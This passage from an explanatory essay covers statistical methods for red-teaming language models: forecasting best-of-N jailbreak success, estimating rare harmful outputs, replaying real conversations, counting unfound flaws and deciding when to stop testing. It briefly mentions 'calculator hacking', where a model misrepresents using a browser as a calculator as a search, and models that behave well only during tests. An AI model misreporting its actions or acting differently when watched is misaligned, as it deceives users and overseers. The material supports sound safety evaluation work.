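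*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this pattern in jailbreak data on 159 harmful requests to Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and a small Llama model. For any single request, the chance that an attacker was still failing after *k* attempts shrank exponentially, as (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The average over all requests usually shrank much more slowly, roughly as *c*/*k*ᵇ, where *c* and *b* are constants fitted to the data, because the most resistant requests make up most of the remaining failures after many attempts. Attacks on the Llama model succeeded for every request within the attempts allowed, and its average failure rate fell faster than *c*/*k*ᵇ predicts.

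Feng, Liu and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests on which an attacker succeeds within *N* attempts is then about 1 − *C*/*N*ᵃ, where *C* and *a* come from the fitted curve. If testers have measured the share *S* after *n* attempts, they can forecast the share after *N* attempts as 1 − (1 − *S*) × (*n*/*N*)ᵃ. For example, if *S* is 60% after 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, the forecast is 84% after 1,000 attempts and 94% after 10,000.

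In their main experiment, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth, so a company that compares attackers on single attempts may prepare for the wrong one.

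The forecast holds only for the attacker, model, judge and set of requests that produced the data. Fitting its curve also requires some successful attacks, so the rule of three is still the better tool after a test that found none.

### Measuring near misses

Even when every attempt fails, testers can forecast rare behaviors if they can measure each prompt's chance of succeeding. A prompt that fails once might succeed one time in 1,000 or one time in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability.

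The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest score among *n* prompts tends to rise linearly with log *n*. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a larger number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in a million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000. If the line continues, the most dangerous of 100,000 would work about once in 60 tries.

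In the main experiment, a model wrote prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to set a precise threshold. Most of the results concern the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. The method also assumes that attackers use the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and the experiment did not include attackers who adapt.

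Measuring such small probabilities by repetition takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the real model would produce it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 100 times likelier to give an answer, that answer gets a weight of one hundredth. The average weight estimates the real model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

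Another test put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small models to see how much a single answer can miss. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when each request was sampled 10,000 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Rewording mattered even more for some requests. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 19% chance when given a plain rewording with nearly the same meaning. Testers who try only one wording can therefore badly misjudge the risk, however many times they repeat it.

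Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case over new prompts from the share *F* of tested prompts whose risk is below some threshold. The chance that at least one of *n* new prompts has a risk above the threshold is 1 − *F*ⁿ. If 99.9% of prompts are below it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 is above it. The method worked well on held-back rewordings of the same requests, but it requires the model's weights, which most outside evaluators can't get. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before they answer.

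*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour using only prompts and answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, searches for similar prompts and repeats. If each of *m* rounds keeps a share *q* of the prompts, and a share *r* of the final group reaches the target behaviour, the estimated probability is *q*ᵐ × *r*. With two rounds that each keep 10%, and half of the final group reaching the target, the estimate is 0.5%.

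Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 prompts with this method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The probability applies to an artificial collection of prompts, and the researchers warn against treating it as a rate for real users. The method is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what customers will see.

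### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a more direct way to estimate how a new model will behave with ordinary users. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. The estimated rate of each kind of bad behaviour is its share of the new answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release.

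The method also reduces evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of the examples in traditional tests.

The full results are less impressive than the median error suggests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better where forecasts are most useful, on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

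The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. OpenAI can probably reduce these differences.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. Past conversations also contain few of the attacks that people will invent for the next model, so OpenAI still considers red-teaming necessary.

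### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. If many species turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces one solution to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German ciphers in the Second World War. The chance that the next observation is a new type is about *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. A common estimate of the number of unseen types is *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice.

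Suppose the shoe shop's testers make 500 attempts and find 12 different refund tricks, six of them once and three of them twice. The next attempt has about a 1.2% chance of finding a new trick, and about six tricks remain to be found. The calculation takes a minute, but the testers have to record every time they find each trick, and many teams record only the first.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these estimates to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. The "species" can be flaws or different paths through the software. Böhme ran a fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and that their errors shrank as the tests got longer.

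Counting paths is particularly helpful when a test finds no flaws. *f*₁ is then zero, so the estimated chance of finding a flaw is also zero, which is too optimistic. But a fuzzer that finds no flaws still finds new paths, and if it keeps finding them, much of the software is untested. AI testers could count kinds of behaviour in the same way, though they would first have to agree on how to tell one kind from another.

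The estimates are less reliable for AI than for forests. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) note that the estimates assume independent inputs, which may not hold for real programs. A good red-teamer deliberately violates this assumption by following up on whatever nearly worked. Their study plan would check 12 estimators on artificial programs whose true number of reachable parts is known. For real software, they propose grouping the same results into 15-minute and then 60-minute blocks to see whether the estimate stays about the same. A red team with good records could do this in an afternoon.

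### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as the shoe shop's 95 hours or the European guideline of 20 business days. A company can plan for it, and testers can point to it if a manager wants to stop early. But a fixed budget doesn't depend on what the testers find. If they discover two serious flaws on the last afternoon, they should probably continue. The shop could keep 20 hours in reserve for this.

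A second rule is to stop when testers have found nothing new for a set time. This makes the stopping point depend on results, but a period without findings is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, testers who have found no new flaws in 40 hours could still expect up to three in the next 40.

Testing until there is a quiet period makes the evidence even weaker. If testers find one flaw every 40 hours on average, they have a 37% chance of finding nothing in any given 40 hours, so they will soon get a quiet period by luck. They may also be tired or out of ideas. Liyanage and colleagues reject a similar shortcut in fuzzing, treating the level at which discoveries flatten out as the maximum, because each new discovery is much harder to make than the last. Before stopping, a company should at least try new testers or a different method.

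A company can also aim for a target cost of attack, as Microsoft's red team suggests. Suppose the shop spends 100 hours on attacks, at £30 an hour, and finds nothing. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to three successes per 100 hours, so a successful attack might cost an average of only £1,000, even though the shop spent £3,000 without finding one. To claim that it had reached its target, the shop would have to spend about three times the target cost without a success, and the claim would cover only attackers like its testers.

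A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim, so it puts less weight on any one test. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases, and Anthropic's risk report, with its eight linked claims, is similar. For the shoe shop, the main claim might be that fraudsters can't take more than £2,000 a month through the assistant. The evidence would be that the payment system enforces the limit, which the shop can check directly, and that refunds go only to the card that paid. Red-teaming would then test whether anyone can get round those controls. The claim could still hold even if testers keep finding new ways to fool the assistant.

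A company using a safety case can stop testing when more tests are unlikely to change the conclusion. This is the most sensible of the four rules for a high-stakes system, but also the easiest to bend, because the company writing the argument usually wants to release the product. The argument may also overlook a way things could go wrong, and evidence for the other claims can't make up for that. METR's criticism of Anthropic's report was partly of this kind, since real incidents had undermined one of the claims. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the release.

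A fixed testing budget with some hours in reserve and a one-page safety case would be enough for the shop. A provider whose safeguards are the only barrier to dangerous abilities needs a full safety case and outside review. Both could use a period of testing with no findings as one piece of evidence, but they shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) criticises those practices on similar grounds, starting with ordinary software. Each yes-or-no branch in a program can double the number of paths through it, so 30 branches can produce more than a billion. Testers can't check them all, so they have to judge the whole program from a sample, which means assuming something about how errors are spread over the untested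 paths.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that language models have the same problem, and that it is worse if a model behaves well only during tests. Repeated red-teaming and retraining can't give the guarantees that policymakers want. In their view, people accept companies' safety claims because they see the companies doing this work, even though it can't support the claims.

Majumdar and colleagues are more sympathetic. They think a company gains a lot from knowing how its system might fail, even if it doesn't address every risk. But they think red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if the company has no process for ranking the findings, repairing the flaws and checking the repairs.

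Some cases fit the charge that red-teaming is theatre well. One tester interviewed in China had a boss who hinted that the defenders should win. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the UK institute could check whether the final safeguards stopped its universal jailbreak.

The main reply to the charge that red-teaming is pure theatre is that it finds real flaws and companies fix them. After attacks by testers, Microsoft's developers repaired the video application and OpenAI rewrote the approval rules for its dots agents.

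The critics are right that no number of failed attacks can show that the success rate is zero, and even the rule of three depends on assumptions about untested attacks. But a defence that failed 1% of the time would have only about a two-in-a-billion chance of stopping all of 2,000 independent attempts. If those attempts contained only 500 separate ideas, the chance would still be less than 1%. The private bounty is therefore good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards failed less than 1% of the time against the people who took part.

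Repairs have value, but a list of them doesn't show how much safer a product has become. That depends on how many flaws remain and whether attackers would have found the ones that were repaired. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's ability to find software flaws, researchers still don't know whether finding flaws in ordinary software eventually uses them up. One study found no clear decline in mature software, while another found a decline in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. The survey also cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, publicly unknown flaws each year. If AI systems were similar, many repairs would remove flaws that no attacker was about to find.

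Jailbreaks are probably easier to rediscover, because attackers share techniques and try the well-known ones first. A company can test this by having two teams work separately and comparing their findings. If each team finds 20 flaws and ten are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40. Together they have found 30, so about ten remain. If only two are the same, the estimate is 200, and fixing everything they found would leave about 160. These estimates are probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first.
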